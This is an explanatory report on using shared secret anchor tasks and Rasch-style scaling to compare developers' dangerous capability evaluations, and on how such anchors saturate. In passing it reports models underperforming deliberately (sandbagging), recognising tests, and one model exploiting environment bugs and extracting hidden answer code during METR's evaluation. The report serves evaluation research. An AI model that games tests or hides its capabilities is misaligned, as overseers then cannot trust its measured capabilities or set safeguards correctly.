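# Saturation and rotation of shared anchor tasks in dangerous capability testing

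## How shared anchor tasks put different developers' results on one scale

Dangerous capability testing measures whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most capable models do much of this testing themselves. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as each setting up its own in-house framework. Scores from different frameworks are hard to compare because the tasks differ.

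Suppose one developer's model solves 60% of the tasks in its suite, and a second developer's model solves 40% of the tasks in a different suite. These percentages alone don't show whether the first model is more capable, the second developer wrote harder tasks, or both.

The choice of tasks can substantially change how capable a model appears. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months before. On its own suite, CAISI (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

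One remedy is to use anchor tasks, which every model under comparison receives, whatever else its developer's suite contains. The anchor tasks in use during one period form an anchor set. The idea comes from educational testing, where it is called "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". One group of students takes form X of an exam, another takes form Y, and both take the anchor, A. The groups don't have to be equally able, because their results on A provide an estimate of the difference in ability. Any difference between their X and Y scores that ability doesn't explain must come from the forms. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, traces the method to the SAT, the American college admissions test, which first used it in 1941.

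For AI, the two forms are two developers' suites and each "group" is a single model. Much of the practical advice carries over. The anchors should resemble the rest of the test in content and average difficulty, and Moses repeats a long-standing recommendation to use at least 20 anchor items or make anchors 20% of the test. Students should not be able to identify the anchors, since they may try less hard on questions that do not count. AI models raise a similar worry. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

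Equal testing conditions are harder to arrange for models than for students. A model's score depends on its prompt, its tools and how much computation it may use. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without the developer's custom prompt. CAISI also measured the capabilities of several American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to reduce refusals. If one developer ran the anchors that way and another left its safeguards on, the second model's refusals would look like inability. An anchor set therefore needs a protocol for running it.

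### The Rasch model and its zero point

To turn anchor results into positions on a scale, one needs a model of how success depends on the test taker and the task. The simplest in common use is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The symbol θ stands for the model's ability, its estimated position on the common scale, and b stands for the task's difficulty, the point on that scale at which a model succeeds half the time. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A model one logit above a task's difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model two logits above solves it 88% of the time.

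The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore cannot estimate the zero point from the data and has to choose it, for instance by setting the average difficulty of some group of tasks to zero.

When two suites have no tasks in common, their results can't be placed on one scale. An analyst could add 5 to the first model's ability and to the difficulty of every task in its suite, leave the second developer's numbers alone, and fit both sets of results just as well. Anchor tasks prevent this because they appear in both suites and each can have only one difficulty. Adding 5 to every difficulty in the first suite would also raise the anchors' difficulty for the second model, and if its ability stayed the same, its anchor results would no longer fit. The anchors therefore give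 both suites the same zero point.

*Equating/Linking with Anchors* (2004), a note in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, describes the usual procedure. The analyst fixes the anchors' difficulties at values from an earlier analysis and uses them to compute each test taker's ability. The analyst then uses those abilities to estimate the difficulties of all the other tasks, and the software adjusts the unanchored values until the whole set fits as well as possible. A pass mark from one test then applies unchanged to the other. In dangerous capability testing, the equivalent of a pass mark would be a threshold above which a developer must add safeguards.

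The Rasch model assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each task a slope, a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An AI system whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving the task if its slope is 2, but only 62% if its slope is 0.5. Under the Rasch model, the estimate of θ depends only on how many anchors the system solves, while under the two-parameter model it also depends on which ones, because steeper tasks get more weight. The two-parameter model also makes the unit of the scale arbitrary, because doubling every ability θ and difficulty b while halving every slope a leaves all predictions unchanged.

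Researchers have not settled which statistical model suits AI data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope, and a model that lets slopes vary. They used the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The slopes varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. CAISI still uses the Rasch model, citing its simplicity and strong predictive performance.

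The case for the simpler statistical model is strongest when few AI models have taken the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, picked the 25 tasks with the steepest slopes in one half, and checked those slopes in the other. The tasks kept only 28% of their apparent slope on one benchmark and 38% on another. Statistical priors that pull extreme values inwards raised these figures to 68% and 76%. A secret anchor set would probably go to far fewer than 192 models, so its slope estimates would be even less reliable.

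The eight benchmarks in the same work measure how models behave, for example whether they refuse harmful requests, and summarising the results required three separate abilities. A single ability may well fail to summarise hazardous skills too. If so, anchors on hacking would be little help in estimating the difficulty of a biology suite, and each field would need its own anchors. CAISI already fits a separate scale for cyber capabilities.

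### A worked example with two developers

In this example, both developers' suites include the same twenty anchors, all with b = 0. Model A solves 12 of them and model B solves 16. Because b = 0, each model's ability is the logarithm of its odds of success on the anchors. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all the tasks in a developer's own suite are equally hard.

| | Model A | Model B |
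|---|---|---|
| Anchors solved, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Ability θ | ln(12/8) = 0.41 | ln(16/4) = 1.39 |
| Score on its own suite | 60% | 40% |
| θ − b on that suite | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Difficulty b of that suite | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| Predicted score on the other suite | 20% | 80% |

A had the higher headline score, but B's suite is about 1.8 logits harder than A's, and B is the more capable model by about one logit. If the developers swapped suites, A's score should fall to 20% and B's should rise to 80%. If they were willing to swap a few tasks, they could check the method by testing this prediction.

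Only the anchors provide a comparison between the two models. The 60% and the 40% are used only to place the suites on the scale. Once the suites are placed, B's developer can use every task in its suite to help estimate its next model's ability, and that estimate will be comparable with the estimate for A.

If the anchors all have a known difficulty of zero, the standard error of each ability estimate is 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of anchors and p is the share solved. This gives 0.46 for A and 0.56 for B. The difference of 0.98 logits favours B, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 and includes zero, so the result from twenty anchors is inconclusive. With eighty anchors and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 0.3 and 1.7.

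The old rule of 20 items is thus a weak guide here. An exam board compares large groups of students, so individual luck averages out. When only two models are compared, luck can average out only across tasks, so there must be enough of them.

Shared models can link results in place of shared tasks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the anchor shared by several test forms can be either a set of items or a set of examinees, and it links subsets of AI benchmarks through the models that took all of them. Developers could similarly run the same openly available model on their private suites without revealing any tasks. The model would need to be strong enough to solve some of the hazardous tasks, because if it failed nearly all of them (a floor effect), its results would be little help in judging which suite was harder.

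### Why anchors are secret, and why they wear out

Anchor tasks for hazardous capabilities have to stay secret partly because the tasks themselves may be dangerous. A realistic problem about making a pathogen more transmissible, together with a marking scheme that spells out a good answer, is a partial set of instructions.

The second reason, which applies to any benchmark, is that a public task can end up in training data, and a model may then solve it from memory. CAISI keeps one of its software engineering tests, PortBench, private. In the April evaluation, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 points on PortBench. Exposure to the public tasks could explain part of the difference between those leads, but the two benchmarks also test different skills, so the results do not prove it.

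Keeping the anchors secret also protects against gaming. A developer that knew them could train its model on them to look strong, or make the model underperform on them to stay below a danger threshold. Unusual answer patterns can reveal some of this gaming. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with extra caution on only some of the tasks, and their statistics detected at least 80% of such cases with a false alarm rate of 10%. Deliberate deception by a developer or a model might be harder to detect than these crude, prompted cases.

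Even anchor tasks kept perfectly secret saturate when models improve fast. CAISI's scale gives an idea of the speed. On this scale, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so one logit is about 174 points. In the April 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI likened DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance to that of GPT-5 from eight months earlier. The gap between the two scores is roughly 2.6 logits. If a model at the older level solved 10 out of 20 equally hard anchors, a model at the newer level would solve 18 or 19. The scale covers five broad domains, so particular hazardous skills may have improved faster or slower.

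Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In CAISI's July assessment, all five models in the results table scored between 95% and 100% on all three mathematics benchmarks. These benchmarks are saturated, meaning they no longer separate the models. The two cyber benchmarks were not yet saturated, with best scores of about 57% and 71%. Any lasting scheme would need planned rotation, retiring some anchor tasks and introducing others.

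### Shared testing at the end of 2026

As of November 2026, there was no public evidence that several developers had included the same secret block of anchor tasks in their dangerous capability suites. Such a block could exist under a confidentiality agreement, but publicly the design is only a proposal.

CAISI's work comes closest to putting different developers' results on one scale. Its overall scale in July 2026 drew on 15 benchmarks, including a private one, and 35 models from several companies. But CAISI runs the tests itself. When one examiner gives every model the same tasks, the whole suite acts as an anchor set, and there is no need to compare private suites. The developers' own suites are still not on the scale.

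Central testing also depends on access. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. By October, AISI was evaluating new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that Washington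 had dropped its request.

Episodes like this are a reason to have developers run the anchor tasks themselves. A developer could report anchor results to a foreign institute without handing over the model. The institute would have to trust that the developer ran the tasks properly, which is a serious weakness, so spot checks would probably be necessary.

Industry bodies have so far offered a draft rating scale and common benchmarks, but no shared anchor tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explained that the system scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four counts. Companies would share a rating scale but no tasks. MLCommons, a non-profit, offers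 a family of safety and security benchmarks called AILuminate. These are common tests, not a hidden block of tasks inside each company's own suite. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators in November, but these concern OpenAI alone.

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 could maintain the shared anchors. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of the year or in early 2027. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) says the body would test advanced models before deployment, and traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who wanted testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". A rotating anchor set would fit that description,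 but there is no public commitment to use one.

Evidence on how such anchors would behave has to come from related practice, some of it quite close. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used the quarter of benchmark questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to put the English and foreign-language versions on one scale. This avoided the assumption that models are equally able in every language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies anchors to safety prompts and addresses a circular problem. Identifying tasks stable enough to be anchors requires a common scale, which itself has to be built from anchors. The researchers tested their selection method on simulated data, in which they knew which prompts were stable.

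Educational measurement has much more experience with anchor items, but its tools were developed for a different kind of data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually involve fewer test takers and far more items than human exams, and that the abilities of AI models may cluster. A secret anchor set would also have few test takers, but it would lack the large number of items, since every hazardous task needs an expert to write it and someone to guard it.

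## What is lost when every model solves the anchors

A saturated anchor set gives evaluators almost no evidence about how far apart the models are in ability. This loss follows from the Rasch formula and begins well before any model reaches a perfect score.

### How the information runs out

A test result is most informative when it is hard to predict. If a model is almost certain to solve a task, watching it succeed adds little to what the evaluator already knew. The standard measure of this is Fisher information, which for a single Rasch task equals

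I(θ) = p(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of solving the task. The value peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error from the worked example is one divided by the square root of the total. For a block of twenty anchors, all with b = 0, this gives:

| Ability θ | Chance of solving each anchor | Expected score out of 20 | Standard error of θ | Chance of a perfect score |
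|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.45 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 73% | 14.6 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 88% | 17.6 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 19.1 | 1.05 | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 19.6 | 1.68 | 70% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 19.9 | 2.74 | 87% |

The standard error at θ = 4 is almost four times as large as at θ = 0. An evaluator would need about 280 anchors of the same difficulty to restore the original precision. The figures in the lower rows also understate the loss of precision, because the formula assumes that the model fails often enough to give a stable estimate, and a model at θ = 4 will usually solve every anchor.

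Spreading the difficulties helps a little. With five anchors each at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the standard error at θ = 4 would fall from 1.68 to 1.33, but the error at θ = 0 would rise slightly.

Choosing steeper anchors makes the problem worse. In the two-parameter model, a task's information is a²p(1−p), so twenty anchors with a slope of 2 give a standard error of 0.22 at θ = 0, half that of the Rasch block. But the error rises to 0.84 at θ = 2 and 6.1 at θ = 4. Anchors chosen because they separate today's models most sharply will therefore lose precision sooner as models improve.

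How long anchors stay useful depends on how fast models improve. CAISI's April 2026 comparison implied a gain of roughly 2.6 logits in eight months. Suppose hazardous skills improved at that rate, starting when the best models scored 50% on a block of anchors. Eight months later, the block would estimate the ability of the new best models with a standard error of about 0.9 logits. After sixteen months, the standard error would be about 3 logits.

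### What a perfect score supports

When a model solves every anchor, maximum likelihood, the usual method of estimating its ability, gives no finite estimate. The method picks the ability θ that makes the observed results most probable. If the model has probability p of solving each anchor, its probability of solving all twenty is p²⁰, which rises from 8% at θ = 2 to 70% at θ = 4 and continues towards 100% as θ increases.

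The result supports a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. A model that solves each anchor with probability 0.861, which corresponds to θ = 1.8, would get a perfect score only 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's ability is above about 1.8, which may be enough for some safety decisions. Doubling the number of anchors at the same difficulty raises the lower bound by only about 0.7 logits, so a score of 80 out of 80 would put θ above 3.3.

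Statistical software may still report a finite ability for a model with a perfect score. Bayesian methods combine the results with a prior, which is an assumption about where abilities usually lie. With a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable ability for a perfect score is 2.1 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 3.2 if it is 2. That difference comes entirely from the analyst's assumption. Under either prior, any two models with perfect scores would get the same estimate, however much their abilities differ.

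### The two developers again

Suppose developers A and B have each released a stronger model and written a harder suite. As before, A's model solves 60% of A's suite and B's model solves 40% of B's suite. This time both models solve all twenty anchors. Here are two accounts of what happened:

| | A is stronger | B is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of model A | 4 | 2 |
| Ability of model B | 2 | 4 |
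| Difficulty of A's suite | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Difficulty of B's suite | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Chance that both models score 20 out of 20 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Predicted score of A on B's suite | 83% | 8% |
| Predicted score of B on A's suite | 17% | 92% |

Both accounts fit the developers' own scores exactly and make the anchor results equally likely, but they imply completely different results if the developers swapped suites. Apart from the two lower bounds, the evaluator knows no more than if there were no common tasks, and can't tell a harder suite from a weaker model.

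Once every model solves the anchors, any later comparison between two developers rests on separate sets of private tasks, with no current tasks in common to check one set against the other. A developer can still compare two of its own models as clearly as before by giving them the same suite. Suites used before saturation also keep the positions that the anchors gave them.

### Saturated for which models?

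A block that can't separate the newest models may still separate weaker ones well. Models at θ = −1 and θ = 1 should solve about 5 and 15 of the twenty anchors, an easily detected difference. Models at θ = 4 and θ = 6 are just as far apart in ability, but both should solve nearly all the anchors (19.6 and 19.95 on average). An institute that wants to know whether openly released models are catching up could keep using anchors that no longer separate the leading models.

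Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, build this dependence into their definition. They call a benchmark saturated when evaluators can no longer reliably distinguish the top-performing models and those models are close to the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, both as shares of tasks solved:

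SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the spread of the top five scores relative to the expected noise. If the spread is tiny, R is near zero and the index S is near 1. n_eff is an effective number of tasks, which the researchers set to the square root of the actual number so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results.

The researchers applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. Of these, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they label high, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The exact counts deserve some caution, because more than half of the benchmarks changed label when the researchers varied the number of top models or the effective number of tasks, although the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same.

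The four private benchmarks in the sample were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four is too few to settle whether secrecy protects a benchmark, but the result fits the expectation that secret anchor tasks saturate too. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is mildly encouraging. Larger benchmarks also looked less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated, since more tasks mean a smaller SE and therefore a larger R.

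The index is less useful for a block as small as an anchor set. If the top five models solve between 18 and 20 of twenty anchors, the index is 0.61. If they solve between 12 and 16, it is 0.64, even though every model still has at least four anchors unsolved. The formula measures how tightly the leading scores cluster and uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can give similar values whether the scores cluster near the maximum or well below it. For anchors, evaluators would do better to publish the standard error of θ at the ability of each model they want to compare. They could then set a requirement in advance, for example that the anchors must be able to detect a difference of one logit.

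### Plateaus with other causes

When several strong models all get the same score below 100%, saturation is only one possible explanation. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, and they admit that this is often hard to tell apart from saturation in practice. The difference matters for danger testing because several kinds of fault can make a saturated anchor set look as if models could still score higher on it.

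Broken tasks are the simplest case. Suppose the scoring scripts of three of the twenty anchors reject correct solutions. Every sufficiently strong model then scores 17 out of 20, which the Rasch formula turns into an ability of 1.7 with an acceptable-looking standard error of 0.63. This is worse than a perfect score, from which the analyst can at least see that the anchors no longer separate strong models. Akhtar and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems on which models appeared to level off. OpenAI reported that many of the problems models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Evaluators can catch such faults by looking at results for individual tasks. If all the strong models fail the same three anchors, and these were not expected to be harder than the rest, a person should check the scoring.

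Some tasks have a ceiling below 100% even when the scoring works as intended, because the prompt does not fully specify what makes an answer good. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. More context can close part of the gap between this ceiling and 100%, and the rest comes from subjective judgement. Using the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, Majumdar found that the saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks and some ambiguous question-answering ones had levelled off well below that. An anchor that asks for a laboratory plan might behave more like a writing task than a mathematical one if the experts marking it disagree about what makes a plan good.

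Refusals can also lower scores, but they are usually visible in the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to spot, because a model that solved the easy anchors and failed the hard ones on purpose would produce the same pattern as a weaker model. Statistical checks for unusual answers would not detect it. Any ability estimate from anchors therefore assumes that the model made an honest attempt.

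Limits on time or on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) can also hold all models at the same level. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes checking after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens. If scores rise when the evaluators raise the limit, the limit caused the plateau.

### METR's estimates at the edge of its task suite

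METR has also documented what happens to a working measurement as models approach the top of its range. It has people and AI models attempt the same software tasks, and it times the people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The statistical model is a close relative of the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

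Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon, so log t replaces difficulty and log h replaces ability. The slope β differs between AI models. In the first half of 2026, the suite had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours.

When a model solves most of the long tasks, its few failures give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate of that length, called the model's horizon, then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the fitted curve, which the easy tasks help to determine. Because of this, a mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 mattered most for recent models. Its software had included a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and removing the penalty lowered the horizons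 of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of earlier models, which were well inside the suite's range, changed less.

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it extended far into long task lengths, where there was little evidence to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

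The same analysis tried other reasonable curve shapes, which gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut its horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of optimisation tasks on which the model had done very well. For most other models, the same change made a difference of 5 to 10%. METR estimated that correcting errors in the human times might reduce the longest horizons by around 30%, though it considered anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible.

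Most of these alternatives still stayed within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. It also found that a single slope for all AI models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each, which further supports using simple statistical models when data are scarce.

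Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with length. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An error of this kind would be hard to detect at the upper end of the suite because it has so few tasks.

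In May 2026 METR added a notice to its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The next month it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

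| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that had provided most of the information. Discarding a similar number of doubtful attempts in the middle of the range would probably have affected the estimate less, because other tasks nearby would still have constrained it.

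METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. Developers with a saturated anchor set would similarly have to rely on evidence that the anchors were supposed to replace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

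### Getting more out of solved tasks

Writing new hazardous tasks is slow and expensive, so evaluators may want to check whether they can learn more from the tasks that every model already solves.

Evaluators could demand greater reliability, for example by passing a model on an anchor only if it succeeds in all ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs a 93% chance of success on each one to have an even chance of passing, so the rule works like raising the anchor's difficulty by 2.6 logits. The models at θ = 4 and θ = 6 would then pass about 83% and 98% of the anchors, so their scores would start to differ visibly.

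Repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Ten attempts at one anchor therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of ten anchors.

Rare failures are also poor evidence about skill. METR does not report a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. An AI model that failed about as often would appear stuck at an ability of around 5 on the anchor scale, however much its skill improved.

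Whether reliability is the right thing to measure depends on the threat. An attacker who can try as often as they like needs only one success, so a model that works nine times in ten is about as dangerous as one that always works. But the last few percentage points of reliability matter a great deal if every attempt risks detection or the model must complete a long chain of steps without help.

Partial credit mainly helps when models fail a task, since a model that completes three of five steps can still get some marks. A model that finishes the task already has all the marks for the steps. To distinguish between successful attempts, graders would have to score quality, such as how complete or efficient the solution is.

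Evaluators could also compare how many tokens, how much time or how many tool calls each solution used, on the theory that a stronger model needs less. Or they could tighten the limits on these resources until the models start failing again. That would restore some spread in the scores, but an anchor with tighter limits is effectively a new task of unknown difficulty, and evaluators would have to place it on the scale.

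### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tested quality scores and simple measures of effort alongside a more promising method. The researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They tried to predict the abilities of 16 models, eight released in late 2025 and eight in early 2026. For each group of eight, they used seven or eight reference models of known ability from the previous half-year.

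The researchers treated a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They gave each prediction method only transcripts of correct solutions to these tasks, so it could learn nothing from whether a model had succeeded. They estimated the models' true abilities from the remaining, harder tasks, using a two-parameter statistical model with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they assigned every target model the average ability of the reference models, which is about the best prediction one can make when all the scores are perfect.

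The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours the first or the second. Comparisons between reference models show how its preferences relate to known differences in ability:

log-odds of preferring r over r′ = k(θ_r − θ_r′)

The constant k measures how sensitive the judge is. After estimating k, the researchers could convert a target model's record against the reference models into a predicted ability.

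The mean squared errors, averaged over the four domains, were as follows:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline (average of the reference models) | 1.37 |
| Judge scores each solution from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Numerical fingerprint of the text (embedding) | 1.01 |
| Simple features such as length and number of tool calls | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3. The typical error fell by less, from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5, but this is still a large improvement.

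The other methods did somewhat better than the baseline on average, but none beat it significantly on the researchers' main test, which also penalises unstable predictions. This is discouraging for graded scoring and also for cost measures, although for the latter the simple features did beat the baseline in coding. In one physics example, the judge graded a weak model and a much stronger one both at 6, but chose the stronger model's answer when comparing the two side by side.

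Pairwise judging worked best in the two domains where models act through tools over many steps. In coding the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity from 1.39 to 0.26. The improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. This suggests that pairwise judging will help more with cybersecurity anchors than with biology anchors, at least if the biology anchors consist of written questions.

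The judges relied heavily on the models' visible reasoning, and removing it raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Companies with closed models usually hide this reasoning from outsiders, but developers that run the anchors themselves would have it. Even without it, the method beat the baseline on all six closed models tested, though only in coding.

However, the judges badly underestimated the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which entered the data in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 placed five such models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low in mathematics. The mean squared error for these five was 6.20, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still far too high. The method based on length and similar features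 did even worse, with a mean squared error of 578 in mathematics for that period. These failures are serious because a safety institute would most want a warning when a new kind of model makes a sudden jump in ability.

The headline result, in which pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline error, also comes from a mild form of saturation, in which weaker models could still fail some of the tasks. A stricter test, closer to an anchor set that every model solves, used only the tasks that every reference and target model in the period had solved. On those tasks, pairwise judging had about half the baseline error. The error was still only 0.19 times the baseline in coding and 0.40 times in cybersecurity, but in science the method was no better than the baseline.

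More transcripts did not always help, because a biased judge repeats its mistakes. In the physics example, the stronger model's answer contained a small mathematical error that no judge noticed. The judge seems to have rewarded a detailed derivation without checking it. A developer could presumably train a model to produce thorough-looking solutions, or terse ones if it wanted the model to seem less capable. The study did not test deliberate manipulation, so its results are weak evidence about developers who would gain from a particular ranking.

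Pairwise judging costs $55 to $105 for each half-year's group of models, far less than writing new hazardous tasks. The transcripts would be at least as sensitive as the tasks, so the judge would have to run in a secure environment.

It therefore seems reasonable to use transcripts to postpone rotation briefly in coding and cybersecurity, perhaps by one generation of models, and to treat the resulting ranking as provisional. Postponing it longer would be risky, because the method depends on recent reference models with known abilities. In science, the error for the early 2026 models rose from 0.25 with references from the previous half-year to 10.39 with references from 2023. Once an anchor set no longer separates the models, evaluators have to measure the new generation on harder tasks before its transcripts can serve as a reference for the next.

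## Keeping old anchors or adding harder ones

Harder tasks can show differences between the newest models again, but the results aren't automatically comparable with those on the old scale. The people running a shared anchor set must decide how many old anchors to keep, how much harder to make the new ones, and when to introduce them. There are reasonable arguments for both keeping and replacing the old anchors.

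### The case for keeping the old anchors

The argument for continuity runs roughly like this:

1. Evaluators want to know how much more capable models have become, so a given ability should mean the same thing next year as it does now.
2. The anchor tasks determine what the scale measures.
3. While the tasks stay the same, evaluators can compare results from different years directly.
4. Once the tasks change, evaluators need a link, an estimated conversion from the scale of one anchor set to that of the next. This adds linking error to every comparison across the change.

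The first two premises seem right. Suppose the old anchors require a model to find flaws in short programs, and the new ones require it to break into a company network over many hours. A model that appears to gain one logit between the two sets may have become better at finding flaws, or only at keeping track of a long job.

The third premise holds only under certain conditions. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds around the world. For comparisons over time, the OECD requires successive rounds to share enough questions that "retain their measurement properties". Reusing a question does not guarantee this. In 2015 PISA made computers its main form of testing and stopped counting questions left blank at the end of a test as wrong, so a slow but accurate pupil could get a higher score for the same answers. AI evaluators would cause a similar shift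 if they kept the anchors but gave models more time or better tools.

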